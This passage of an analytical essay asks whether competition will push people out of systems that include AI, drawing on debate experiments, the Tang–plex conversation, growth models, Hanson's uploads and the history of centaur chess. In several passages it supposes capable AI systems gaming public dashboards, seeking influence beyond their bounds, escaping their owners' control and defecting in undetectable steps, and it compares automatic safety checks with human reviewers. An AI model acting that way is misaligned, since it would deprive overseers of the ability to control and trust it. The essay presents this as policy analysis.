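A Qwen model without that preparation eventually caught up with the one prepared on dialogue, so dialogue speeds up learning but may not improve final performance. The training experiments used small models and only two kinds of task, arithmetic puzzles and spotting false political headlines. The AI judge also makes mistakes. When it identified speakers in transcripts of human debates, it attributed 82% of the words correctly with two speakers but only 69% with four.

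Written reasoning is also an uncertain guide to how a model reaches its answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the final answer does not always follow from the reasoning before it, and that it is unclear how the model chooses between contradictory lines of reasoning. A debate in the written reasoning might therefore have little influence on the answer. The experiment with the surprise feature reduces this worry, since changing the feature changed the accuracy, but it doesn't show that every apparent debate affects the answer.

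### Do mixed societies need people?

The experiment supports the claim that debate improves reasoning, but it weakens the case for including people. No person took part in the debates, and one model produced all the voices after learning from text how people argue. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the debates are discussions in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Either way, a company could run the whole society in its own data centre.

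Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single colossal mind, but their alternative could leave people out just as completely. They imagine an agent that creates a society of agents to solve a hard problem. Members of that society create smaller societies for the parts they can't solve, and each society disappears once its problem is solved. People might set the original problem, but they have no part in solving it. Even in a mixed society, a trillion agents would outnumber eight billion people by 125 to one. People could still have control, since a few managers can direct thousands of workers, but it would then depend on the positions they held.

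Evans and colleagues want to make AI safe partly by building institutions, because correcting models one by one can't keep up with billions of agents. Their example is a courtroom, which works because judge, attorney and jury are defined roles, "independent of who occupies them". These roles are the weak point, because Evans and colleagues also say that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to perform a role. This goes further than saying that a court can replace one judge with another. If that standard applies to people too, an AI system that judged as well as people do could replace every human judge.

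In their examples of checks, too, AI does the checking. A labour department's AI would test a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a judicial AI would decide whether the executive's AI met constitutional standards. They reject the idea of financial regulators hiring business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI-assisted traders because the graduates would be too weak for the job, which is the efficiency objection applied to human overseers.

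They insist that "humans remain in the loop", and that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. One defence of this position is that people make different mistakes from AI, so they catch errors that AI systems share. This is sound in principle, but its strength depends on how good people are at catching those errors. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 10, 2026* (2026), a commentator's newsletter, reported that an automatic check on Anthropic's coding agent blocked 89% of harmful actions in tests, while only 13.6% of paid human participants refused them.

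If those figures are right, the automatic check lets through 11 of every 100 harmful actions. If a person then reviews those 11, and refuses 13.6% of harmful actions whether or not the software has missed them, the person will stop one or two. A more careful reviewer who caught 70% would stop about eight, while an identical copy of the software would stop none. A different AI system that also caught 70%, and whose mistakes were equally unrelated to the first system's, would stop about eight as well. The extra protection therefore comes from variety among the checkers, and people are one source of that variety.

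Evans and colleagues have a better reply, based on people's interests. In the American system they admire, the branches of government check one another, and citizens can also vote out many of the people who run them. If AI systems held every office, they might restrain one another perfectly and still neglect everyone else. An unemployed person who loses a benefit has a reason to complain that no auditing system has. People therefore need offices and votes to protect themselves, even if AI systems are better at the technical work.

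That protection is a reason for people to keep their places, and I would not want to give it up, but it doesn't show that they will keep them. A society of AI agents could solve problems, trade and audit itself without following the advice, so human membership is largely a recommendation about how to build institutions. Researchers at Facebook have made a similar recommendation about AI research, proposing that people and machines improve AI together instead of letting it improve itself. Jack Clark, in his newsletter *Import AI*, called that a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve.

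### Systems too large to oversee

Institutions can check an AI system only if somebody knows where it begins and ends, and Schneider doubts that anyone will. She argues that people are becoming parts of one or more global brains, which she pictures as worldwide networks of AI services, devices and users that adapt as they interact. She calls people *d-nodes*, short for dynamical nodes, when they both send information to such a network and receive feedback from it. A beach camera that only sends pictures is a one-way node.

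Social media users already fit the first description. A user lingers over an angry post, the platform shows more like it, and the user's next reaction guides the next selection. Schneider argues that platforms exploit emotional learning this way to keep people watching, and that chatbots could do it more effectively because they can adapt to each person's weaknesses. The control objection already applies here, since users have little say over what the platform does even though they participate constantly and it depends on their attention for money.

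Under her definition, anything that computes a function or supplies sensory information can be a node, including a chip or a server, so people have no special protection. Machines may already be the more active part of the internet. The Innermost Loop reported that machine traffic on the web overtook human traffic in May 2026, and that the finance chief of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, expects it to reach 1,000 times the human level within five years. However, traffic is a poor measure of importance. If a traveller asks an agent to find a flight and it loads 200 pages, the agent generates almost all the traffic, but the whole search is for the traveller.

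Schneider distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, from an autonomous one, which pursues its own goals. Most people would lack control over either. A government could use a leashed network to watch its population, and an autonomous network might escape even its owners' control.

She is most concerned about systems that nobody designed as a whole. Companies test their own models, but services from rival companies interact, and no company or government has authority over the combination. She compares testing one model at a time to studying a single bird in order to explain how a flock moves. Her evidence that dangerous behaviour could emerge is suggestive at best. It includes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which teams of AI players learned to hoard objects, which is very different from a worldwide network resisting control.

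Finding a network's boundaries is a more immediate difficulty. Suppose a firm's hiring tool sends applications to another company's language model, which consults a third company's search engine. An applicant with a common name is rejected because the search returns another person's criminal record. Each company might test its own service and find that it works as intended. An auditor would have to trace the whole chain, and some of it might be secret or change from day to day.

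This is a serious problem for the checks that Evans and colleagues recommend. A labour department might use one AI system to audit another without knowing that both rely on the same underlying model. The audit would look independent but add very little. Regulators could require companies to disclose which models and data their services use. But Schneider also suspects that governments run secret systems that draw on public ones, and disclosure rules probably wouldn't cover those.

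That suspicion makes her larger claim hard to test, because a global brain with hidden abilities could go undetected. She accepts that she cannot tell whether one exists, and says only that one is likely within five to ten years if current trends continue. Her account of people's position within existing networks doesn't depend on that forecast, since services can manipulate users who know about them.

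People also find it hard to leave these networks. In Schneider's example, an office edits all its documents in Google Docs, so an employee who refuses to use the service can't do the job. Someone who left a worldwide network would have to give up much of ordinary working life, and their departure would hardly affect the network unless many others left at the same time.

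## Whether competition removes people from systems that include AI

If one person's departure hardly affects a network, its owners may find that it also runs well with far fewer people. According to the efficiency objection, they would then have little choice but to drop the people it didn't need, because rivals that kept fewer people would outgrow them.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discussed this question with an AI safety researcher who goes by the name plex in an October 2025 conversation published on SayIt, an online transcript archive. Tang distinguished *symbiosis*, in which partners stay separate until one of them takes over, from *symbiogenesis*, in which a larger agent takes a smaller one into itself, as an ancient cell took in the ancestor of the mitochondrion. Tang hoped that symbiogenesis would be more stable, with people keeping some agency inside the larger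 agent and the larger agent representing them.

plex replied that a more capable agent sees further ahead, and can use its influence to gain more influence, so that even a modest lead tends to grow. Larger agents that reduced human input to their decisions would win, leaving people "an unnecessary appendage". People might survive, but with only as much relevance as the larger agents found convenient, and plex thought anyone alive today would find that horrifying.

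The main weakness of Tang's comparison is that symbiogenesis could explain how a larger agent comes to include people, but not why it would go on serving them after it stopped needing them. A trade union represents its members because they can vote out its leaders, whereas a cell maintains its mitochondria because it would die without them. That dependence ends if the cell acquires substitutes, as the ancestors of the oxymonads did.

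Tang then brought up the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels where AI systems called Minds run enormous ships and enjoy having people aboard. plex thinks the Culture is a reasonably successful utopia, but only because the Minds share values and would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. If each Mind pursued power for itself, those that devoted fewer resources to people would gradually outcompete the others.

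A rule that requires systems to include people might not help much. plex imagined a rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious people, and expected competing Minds to comply using as few resources as possible. Suppose a good life takes 50 units of resources per passenger per year and bare survival takes 2. A ship that gives its passengers good lives uses 5 million units a year, and one that barely keeps them alive uses 200,000, yet both obey the rule. A law that requires a human reviewer has the same weakness if the reviewer can satisfy it with a glance.

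Tang compared this to someone who has to keep a garden and puts in a few plastic plants. plex answered that the other Minds might see that the plants were plastic, but nothing would unite them to punish the offender.

### Bounded AI and the phase-out of Freon

Tang would build protection from the bottom up. People would first get control of AI they already use, such as the systems that recommend posts and videos. Communities would use these improved systems to coordinate better, then create AI stewards, which Tang calls "Kamis", that each care about only one community. A steward would act like a team coach, with a duty to the relationships between members rather than to any single member's wishes.

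Tang takes inspiration from Coherent Blended Volition, which Ben Goertzel proposed in 2012. It relies on people's own ability to combine what they want over time, instead of asking AI to work out what they would ultimately want.

plex liked every step except the last. A capable system that can partly shape its own development tends to seek more influence, so plex doubts that a steward would stay within its bounds. plex also worried that solutions that look good locally could add up to something bad. For example, 100 stewards might each secure more water for their own town from the same river. Every town would be pleased with its steward until the river ran dry.

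Tang answered by applying the same kind of reasoning one level up, with the towns forming a river council. This follows the tradition of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. plex found this plausible but wasn't confident that it would hold as the system grew. The council also brings back the problem of the plastic plants, because it can't save the river unless it can stop a steward from taking too much water.

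Tang also suggested public dashboards that measure things people care about, such as political polarisation, so that everyone can see when AI systems depart from human preferences. plex expected the dashboards to help for a while. But a measure becomes less reliable once somebody has a reason to manipulate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system could keep every measure at a good level while people suffered in ways nobody had thought to measure.

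Tang and plex disagreed most directly about money. Tang thought that if everyone knew that bounded, steerable systems gave better returns, building an unbounded one would seem as irresponsible as making Freon, a brand of refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, and investors would stay away. plex thought unbounded systems would earn much more. Many owners would like to tell an AI system to build them a billion-dollar company and then leave it alone.

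Tang asked why, in that case, people had stopped making Freon. plex answered that manufacturers had reasonably good replacements and faced enough pressure, and added that nobody has yet held back a technology with anything like the economic and strategic importance of AI. Tang disputed the history, saying that the alternatives were known but underdeveloped, and not yet commercially viable on a large scale, when governments committed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such chemicals. Tang said the treaty's deadline forced companies to invest in the alternatives.

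Tang's version of the history makes Freon a good precedent for enforcement, but it doesn't support the claim about returns, because manufacturers would not have needed a deadline if the safer product had already been more profitable. A fridge with a new refrigerant still keeps food cold, but a firm that has to keep people in its decisions may lose much of the speed it wanted from AI. Scientists can detect banned refrigerants in the air, whereas plex thinks finding out how unbounded an AI system is takes far more resources than hiding it.

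Both may be right about returns, but at different times. Tang pointed out that most AI systems that make money today need to be steerable to some degree. Limits on AI, like the invented firm's human reviewer, may save more money than they cost while agents make many expensive mistakes, then become a burden as those mistakes grow rarer.

By the end, Tang and plex agreed that lasting protection requires something that can stop defectors. Tang accepted that a community could govern itself very well and still lose to an outsider that spent nothing on its gardens, if nobody could punish that outsider. Tang thinks well-defended communities could establish the rules and the larger players could then impose them on everyone else. plex is less hopeful, because a player can defect gradually, in steps too small for others to detect.

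They also agreed on one good outcome without further competition. A well-coordinated humanity might conclude that it could not safely take the next step in AI, and stop.

### How fast a slower system loses ground

An invented example makes the efficiency objection exact. Suppose two kinds of system each start with half the world's resources. Staffed systems keep people and unstaffed systems don't. Because staffed systems spend resources on people, they grow more slowly by d a year. With continuous growth, their share of all resources after t years is

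1 / (1 + e^(dt)),

where e is about 2.718. The share falls to 10% when e^(dt) reaches 9, which takes ln(9)/d years, or roughly 2.2/d.

| Growth that staffed systems give up each year | Years until their share is 10% | Years until their share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | about 2,200 | about 4,600 |
| 1 percentage point | about 220 | about 460 |
| 10 percentage points | about 22 | about 46 |

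d depends on how fast the economy grows as well as on how much the staffed systems spend on people. If they spend 5% of their income on people and reinvest the rest at a return of 20% a year, that spending lowers their growth rate by 1 percentage point. At a return of 100% a year, it lowers their growth rate by 5 points, and their share falls to 10% in 44 years instead of 220. If AI sped up the economy, the same spending would therefore reduce their share much sooner.

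plex suggested that the race might take only a few years. For the staffed share to fall to 10% in three years, d would have to be about 73 percentage points. Populations of software agents might differ that much in growth, but large economies never have.

Enforcement can reverse the result. If a penalty slows unstaffed systems by more than d, the staffed share grows. With d at 10 points and a penalty of 12, it would reach 90% in about 110 years.

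That assumes the penalty reaches every unstaffed system. Suppose one in ten can hide permanently. The hidden systems start with 5% of all resources and the staffed systems with 50%, but the hidden ones still grow faster by d. They catch up after ln(10)/d years, which is about 230 years if d is 1 percentage point and 23 if it is 10. Enforcement with a permanent gap therefore only delays the loss. In practice, a hidden system might become easier to find as it grew, so enforcers would have some chance of closing the gap in time.

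Besides the absence of enforcement, the model assumes that rivalry continues. If one system defeated the others, or if they all merged, no rival would be left to outgrow the remaining system, and its treatment of people would depend on what it valued. It could keep people for as long as it liked, even if that took considerable resources, or drop them without any pressure to do so.

The model also treats each system's policy as permanent, although few firms or governments have kept one policy for 22 years, let alone 220. A staffed firm that was falling behind could copy its rivals and dismiss its staff within months, so people might be removed far sooner than in the table. An unstaffed firm could also hire people after a scandal or a change of government.

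Finally, the model treats people as a net cost. If customers paid enough extra for human service, d would be negative and the unstaffed systems would shrink instead. *Technology will destroy human nature* warns of the opposite case, using Spiegelman's monster as an example. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of RNA, the genetic material of a virus, in a test tube with everything needed to copy it. Shorter strands were copied faster and outcompeted the original, so the RNA lost most of its genes. According to the essay, people will face a similar temptation to shed whatever new technology makes unnecessary, until they are no longer recognisably human.

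The winning RNA in Spiegelman's experiment could no longer infect a bacterium. It won only while Spiegelman supplied what its missing genes used to provide. An unstaffed firm might likewise outgrow its rivals only while other people maintained the roads, settled its disputes and bought its products. If all firms became unstaffed, something else would have to do these things, and if nothing could, people would no longer be a net cost.

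Systems that include people can also lose share without disappearing. If unstaffed systems grew by 5% a year and staffed ones by 4%, the staffed systems would be more than 6,000 times their original size by the time their share fell to 10%. The people in them could be very rich. The loss of share becomes dangerous when the total can no longer grow. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that technological progress may keep wages up for some time, but that land and energy will probably become the main constraints in the long run. It describes as highly plausible a subsequent fall in human wages below what people need to live. Anyone who kept people employed would then in effect be subsidising them.

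### Minds that can copy themselves

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry in 2004, when he argued that unrestrained evolution could go on producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating everything people care about. He thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this, which is close to what Tang and plex concluded.

Ten years earlier, in *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) had worked out in detail a case in which engineers learn to copy a particular person's brain into a computer before they learn to write equally intelligent software. Such an "upload" could work, earn money and make copies of itself.

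Hanson imagines that human contract lawyers earn 100,000 a year, and that one uploaded lawyer thinks life is worth living on 5,000 a year, plus 3,000 to repay the loan for the computer. As long as the wage is above 8,000, another copy of that lawyer can cover its expenses and be glad to exist. If nobody stops the copying, the wage falls towards 8,000. There are then more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their work, and a large fraction of the profession are copies of one person.

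Competition in this case replaces most human workers but keeps human minds. Uploads who value life even when it is hard or short would make more copies than those who insist on comfort, so their values would spread. Hanson still thought people should accept uploads, or at worst tax them, because total wealth would rise and everyone could end up better off.

Hanson later explained the wage to Gizmodo. It would fall to the cost of running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive minds to compete for the job. If training one lawyer costs a million and 100,000 copies share the cost, training adds only 10 to the price of each copy. Wages would be far below what a human needs to survive. Hanson agreed that minimum wage laws could force them higher, but a country that passed such a law alone would still have to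 compete with countries that didn't.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* drops the assumption that the machines are copies of people. In its growth model, output depends on technology, labour, ordinary computers and other capital. While machines that can replace people are too expensive to build, computers complement people and wages rise with output per person. Once such machines are cheap enough to supply labour, a human worker can earn no more than one costs, and wages fall along with computer prices.

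Hanson gave some numerical cases in which computer prices halve every two years, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and labour's weight in production is 0.25. In one variation, people keep a small range of jobs because customers want a human to serve them, and labour's weight falls to 0.05 instead of zero.

| Who can do the work | Growth a year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| People, with ordinary computers | 4.3% | 16 years |
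| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
| Machines can do every job except some human services | about 31% | 27 months |

Hanson did not model competition between these economies, but his figures give an estimate of d. If a country that kept some services for people competed with an equally large one that didn't, d would be about 14 percentage points, and the first country's share of their joint output would fall to 10% in about 16 years. Wages would rise with output in the slower economy and fall in the faster one, so workers would do better in the country whose share was shrinking.

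The estimate is rough because machines in the model don't wear out and owners can add them instantly. The people who pay for human service want it, so they get something they value in return for slower growth. They would be in danger only if the faster-growing country used its size to take their resources.

People in either economy could still grow rich as owners. If they keep a fixed share of all capital, their income can rise quickly while wages collapse. Hanson has written that the few future humans who are not robots might keep a high standard of living while most of their robot descendants live near subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan restated this view on the website Econlib, writing that people would consume far more than machines because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

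When Hanson's book *The Age of Em* described robots as "dominating the world", Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that robots would dominate people no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. The comparison shows how people could live well without being needed for their work. But shareholders receive dividends because courts make companies respect their rights. People who lived off machines would depend on enforcement as much as the passengers on plex's ships do.

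The fixed share is also an assumption. Owners who spend much of their income lose share of total capital each year to owners who reinvest nearly all of theirs, for the same reason that the staffed systems shrink. If AI systems or their most frugal owners reinvested more than everybody else, most people's share would decline even if nobody broke a law.

In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson says he first looks for what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it. He therefore assumes that social systems will mostly fail to stop robots from "sidelining ordinary humans". He also warns against overestimating people's ability to change the future. His work is good evidence about which way competition pushes, but it cannot show that enforcement would fail, because he starts by assuming that it mostly will.

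### Making AI depend on people

Some people hope to avoid needing a permanent enforcer by building AI systems that cannot work without human beings. They argue that mutual dependence is the only stable arrangement in which people remain agents in their own right. In their view, AI kept as an obedient tool would lose to AI with more initiative, and AI kept in isolation would be too limited to compete. Open conflict would end with one side winning. An all-powerful AI might be stable, but people would have no lasting protection under it.

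The partnership would need deliberate design. For instance, an AI system might be unable to move money or control a power station without approval from several independent groups of people. Developers might train models so that they could not perform well without regular feedback from a wide range of people, who could also veto changes. Several competing suppliers would prevent any one system from controlling everything.

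These precautions are sensible, but the reasoning used to show that they are stable also counts against them. If obedient AI loses because rivals give their systems more initiative, partnership should lose to rivals that skip the approvals. Suppose two banks use the same AI system, but one requires three human signatures for every large payment. If the signatures take an hour and rarely prevent a mistake, the other bank has the same competitive advantage that supposedly makes obedient AI unstable.

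The dependence would also be weaker than a cell's dependence on its mitochondria, because engineers could change the software so that it no longer required human signatures. People would be necessary only because of that rule, so they would keep their place only as long as somebody prevented others from building the system without it.

Critics of the idea that people will remain essential to systems that include AI expect competition to remove them because they will perform worse than machines. In physical work, machines are stronger and can operate in heat that would kill a person. In intellectual work, computers have standard parts that exchange information far faster than people can speak or type. In reproduction, people contribute nothing from their own bodies to new machines, and the factories need chemicals and temperatures that are deadly to living things. These critics think combinations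 of people and machines might do well for a time but would eventually lose to machines alone.

This shows that machines could become better than people at almost everything, but not that competition would remove people. Slower workers can still be worth keeping when faster ones are scarce, as with Restrepo's potters. The critics need the stronger claim that people would cost more to keep alive than they contributed. This is most likely when land and energy run short, because people need farmland, clean air and a mild climate, which machines could do without.

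Defenders of partnership between people and AI point out that systems combining different kinds of parts often do best. Today's AI runs on graphics chips, which do the heavy calculation, and ordinary processors, which manage the rest, and few engineers expect one kind of chip to replace both soon. This shows that different parts can stay together for a long time under intense competition. But each chip keeps its place because it does some work more efficiently than the other, and people disagree about whether humans will keep such an advantage over AI.

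Another suggestion is that AI systems might protect people out of self-interest. An AI system that expects to exist for a long time cannot know whether stronger systems will one day surround it. To protect itself, it might support rights for every individual, however weak, including people. This would supply the enforcement that Tang and plex agree on, without relying on human strength.

The suggestion works only if much of the power belongs to AI systems that last as individuals and care about their future. Agents started for one task and then deleted would have no use for insurance. Even a long-lived system might prefer narrower insurance. If the weakest position it could imagine for itself were still far stronger than a human being's, it could support rights that began at that level and left people out. AI systems and people also have different needs, so a right to electricity and spare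 parts would be of little help to someone who needed food.

### Protection that has to last

Whoever enforces the rules must keep enforcing them. *Designing for perpetual control* compares this task to building a perpetual motion machine. An AI system that runs by itself and keeps learning also keeps changing, and perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are safe for people. Engineers would have to correct every dangerous change for as long as the system ran, which the essay argues they could not do because of the complex evolutionary processes involved.

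The conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If protection has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century, and over a long enough period it is almost certain to fail. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and halves every ten years as people learn from their mistakes, the chance that protection never fails is about 82%. The essay offers no measurement showing which case is closer to the truth. A risk that rises as AI becomes more capable would be worse than either.

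One reader of *Designing for perpetual control* replied that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same argument would count against human control of human affairs. The reader also asked who is supposed to be in control. The reader thought people probably could not control much more intelligent systems for long, but those systems might control one another. People would then be like the Culture's passengers, who live well because the Minds would stop any Mind that harmed them, but who could do very little if the Minds changed their policy.

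## Teams of people and machines, from chess to medical diagnosis

Critics of partnership between people and AI expect mixed teams to do well for a time and then lose to machines alone. Chess offers the longest record for checking that forecast. In 1985, the year Garry Kasparov became world champion, he played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1997 he lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that evaluated 200 million moves a second. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that such contests were interesting only between about 1994 and 2004, because earlier machines were too weak for a world champion and later ones were too strong.

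### Amateurs who beat grandmasters

Kasparov thought people and computers had opposite strengths. In 1998 he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer during play, a format he called Advanced Chess. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The computers helped both players plan by checking their ideas for tactical mistakes, but they also substituted for calculation, one of Kasparov's best skills, so he no longer had an advantage in it.

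In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran four chess programs on three ordinary computers. They were rated 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents were grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, a player that much weaker can expect to score about one point in 300 games.

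Kasparov put the amateurs' success down to their skill in "coaching" the computers to look very deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a better way of working could let weak players beat strong ones. The final lasted only four games and ended 2.5–1.5, so it can't show how much the way of working mattered. But the amateurs had also come through a qualifying event and beaten several strong teams. At the time, neither the grandmasters' knowledge nor Hydra's speed could fully replace the amateurs' judgment about where the machines should look.

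Mixed teams kept this advantage for some years. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) describes freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which such teams outperformed both the best people and the best machines. *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, discussed data from Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess. It reported that pairs of people and machines had played a striking share of the most accurate games on record, but suggested that this advantage might soon end.

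Regan measured accuracy by having a strong chess program, or engine, evaluate the moves. He first used Rybka, but acknowledged that many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of it, so it might have favoured moves those versions had suggested. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* therefore repeats the comparison with a different engine, Stockfish 4. Another bias worked against the teams, because Regan compared them with engines from computer championships held up to five years after the last freestyle event.

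### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess provides a longer record. Players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. Its world championship finals have produced fewer and fewer wins.

| Final | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | The champion had 12 more wins than losses |
| 28th | 2013–2016 | The champion won 4 games and drew 12; 87% of all games were draws |
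| 32nd | 2020–2022 | The champion had 2 more wins than losses |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 draws, and 10 wins that followed a player's death |
| 34th | Since December 2024 | 54% of games had finished by August 2026, all as draws |

The players in the 28th final still thought they mattered. The Washington Times (2016) quoted the champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, as saying that nobody could get a significant result without engines, and that success came from feeding the computer more good ideas than the opponent did. Fischer argued in *A 30 month tournament* that the continuing success of certain players proved they did more than copy engine moves. This is reasonable evidence, since Aleksandr Dronov won the title three times between 2010 and 2018 against opponents who could buy the same engines, but a repeat winner might also have had faster computers.

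The American player Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, has published examples of what a person could add. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which the engines of the time recommended castling because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. The pawn was worthless because the defender could set up a blockade. Edwards chose a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won 56 moves later, far beyond what the engines could calculate. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a move that seemed at first to lose a piece. Edwards had thought of the move, and the computer had confirmed that it worked.

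By the 32nd final, this had become much harder. Against Sergey Osipov, Edwards had a four-step plan to force a black pawn down the board, and needed 37 moves to get it to the square he wanted next. The following step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Osipov to claim a draw. Edwards tried something else, and the game was drawn. One of his wins in that final came from a clerical error.

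Edwards attributes the change to engines that evaluate positions with neural networks, which he thinks transformed correspondence chess in about two years. Judging by his examples, people lost most of their advantage between 2017 and 2022. They probably lost it earlier in faster games, where they have less time to find what an engine has missed.

The 33rd ICCF World Championship final had 17 players. While it was under way, a member of a computer chess forum predicted that its only win might come from somebody miscopying an engine's move. A later post in the thread, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, started by Uski (2023), reported that Dronov, one of the players, had died that December. Tani (2025) gives the outcome in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The ten players who had not finished their games against Dronov when he died were awarded wins. They drew all their other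 games and shared the title, half a point ahead of the six who had already drawn with him.

So many draws don't prove that people add nothing. If chess is a draw with good play, no opponent can beat an engine that never makes a serious mistake, so even a helpful human partner wouldn't produce wins. The finals also included no engines playing alone, so they don't directly compare engines with and without people. They do show that being the better player no longer leads to wins. An owner who only wanted strong moves would have little reason to pay for a person.

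The writer Gwern had forecast something like this. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports his claim that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years before the person became a liability. Another reader objected to generalising from chess, which has limited options and no hidden information. Gwern replied that, in that case, Kasparov and others should not have generalised from chess when mixed teams were winning. He was right about that, but mixed teams seem to have lasted longer than ten years in correspondence chess.

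### Why people still play

Correspondence chess players still have full control of their moves but have lost most of their usefulness, the reverse of what the control objection describes. They can reject anything an engine recommends, but players who care about the result have little room to do so. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards warns that playing his favourite defence, the Kan Sicilian, would now risk defeat. He describes his contribution as finding an effective interface between human reasoning and computing power.

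People remain because the competition exists for them. Fischer notes that chess is a hobby for everyone in these finals. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) records that entries for the preliminary round of the championship rose by about 23% in a year, although entries for another series of tournaments had fallen by 8% in 2025. The top of the sport looks less healthy, as the organisers of the 34th final could find only 15 qualified players willing to take part, instead of 17.

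Organisers are trying to make results depend on the players again. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports that about 98% of games in many tournaments are now draws, and describes a trial of different scoring that began in November 2025 with 13 players. A win earns five points, an even draw earns each player two, and a draw in which one side has more material earns that side three points and the other side one. A separate division without engines would be simpler, but ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director* lists it among the ideas that failed to win a majority of its rules committee. It would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can see a home player's screen.

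One reader told Nickel that correspondence chess had become unnecessary because engines already play each other in their own championship. That is true if the purpose is to produce the best possible chess. A chess club can also exist for its players' enjoyment, but a hospital's patients care more about getting correct diagnoses than about whether doctors enjoy making them.

### What 106 experiments found

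*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Across 370 comparisons, the combination performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

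Which of these two averages is relevant depends on whether a clinic has to employ a doctor anyway. If it does, it should compare the doctor with and without AI, and will usually gain by adding AI. A clinic that is free to use AI alone should compare the combination with either the doctor alone or AI alone, whichever performs better, and may get worse results by adding the doctor.

The result also depended on who was better to begin with, as combining people and AI tended to help when people were better and to hurt when AI was. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time and AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%, less than AI alone.

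Decision tasks, in which people chose between given answers, showed losses on average. Creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, showed gains on average, but they made up only about a tenth of the comparisons, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One plausible reason is that a writer can keep the good paragraphs in a machine's draft and replace the bad ones, whereas someone choosing a diagnosis often has to accept one answer and discard the other.

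The machines in the meta-analysis are now outdated. Most of its experiments used systems built for one narrow task, before anyone had access to today's general models. But the pattern it found, that the outcome depends on which partner is stronger, has a simple explanation that holds regardless of when the experiments were done.

### When a weaker partner helps

Suppose a machine answers 90% of questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 72, only the machine is right on 18, only the person is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2. If somebody always picked the right answer when only one of them was right, the pair would score 98.

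Nobody picks perfectly. Exactly one partner is right on 26 questions, and the machine alone would already get 18 of those. The pair beats the machine only if it picks correctly in more than 18/26 of these cases, or about 69%. Tossing a coin would bring the pair down to 85, which is worse than ignoring the person. In general, if the machine is right with probability m and the person with probability p, the pair must pick correctly in more than this fraction of cases:

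m(1 − p) / [m(1 − p) + p(1 − m)]

When the machine improves to 99%, only the machine is right on 19.8 questions in 100, and only the person is right on 0.8. The bar rises to 19.8/20.6, or about 96%. Someone who picks the right answer in 85% of disagreements raises the result from 90% to about 94% with the older machine. Like the firm's reviewer, this person has got no worse, but with the better machine they lower the result from 99% to about 97%.

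A person's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much they can add as a partner. The table compares three people who could work with the 90%-accurate machine.

| Partner | Partner's accuracy | Machine's 10 errors that the partner gets right | Highest possible score for the pair | Score if the pair picks correctly 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert who thinks like the machine | 89% | 1 | 91% | 90.6% |
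| A person with independent errors | 80% | 8 | 98% | 94.1% |
| A person who knows what the machine doesn't | 70% | 10 | 100% | 94.0% |

The expert is the most accurate of the three but adds almost nothing, because the expert and the machine fail on nearly the same questions. The person who is right only 70% of the time can correct all of the machine's errors. But that person also disagrees with the machine on 30 questions where the machine is right, so the pair benefits only if it chooses well between their answers.

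Picking well means knowing when to defer. People can judge a colleague by asking how sure they are and why. Shoresh and Loewenstein point out that human teams often discover their relative strengths by talking, but that this isn't possible with a neural network that can't explain itself. Present-day language models give explanations, but these can be fluent even when the answer is wrong, so they may not help people decide whether to defer.

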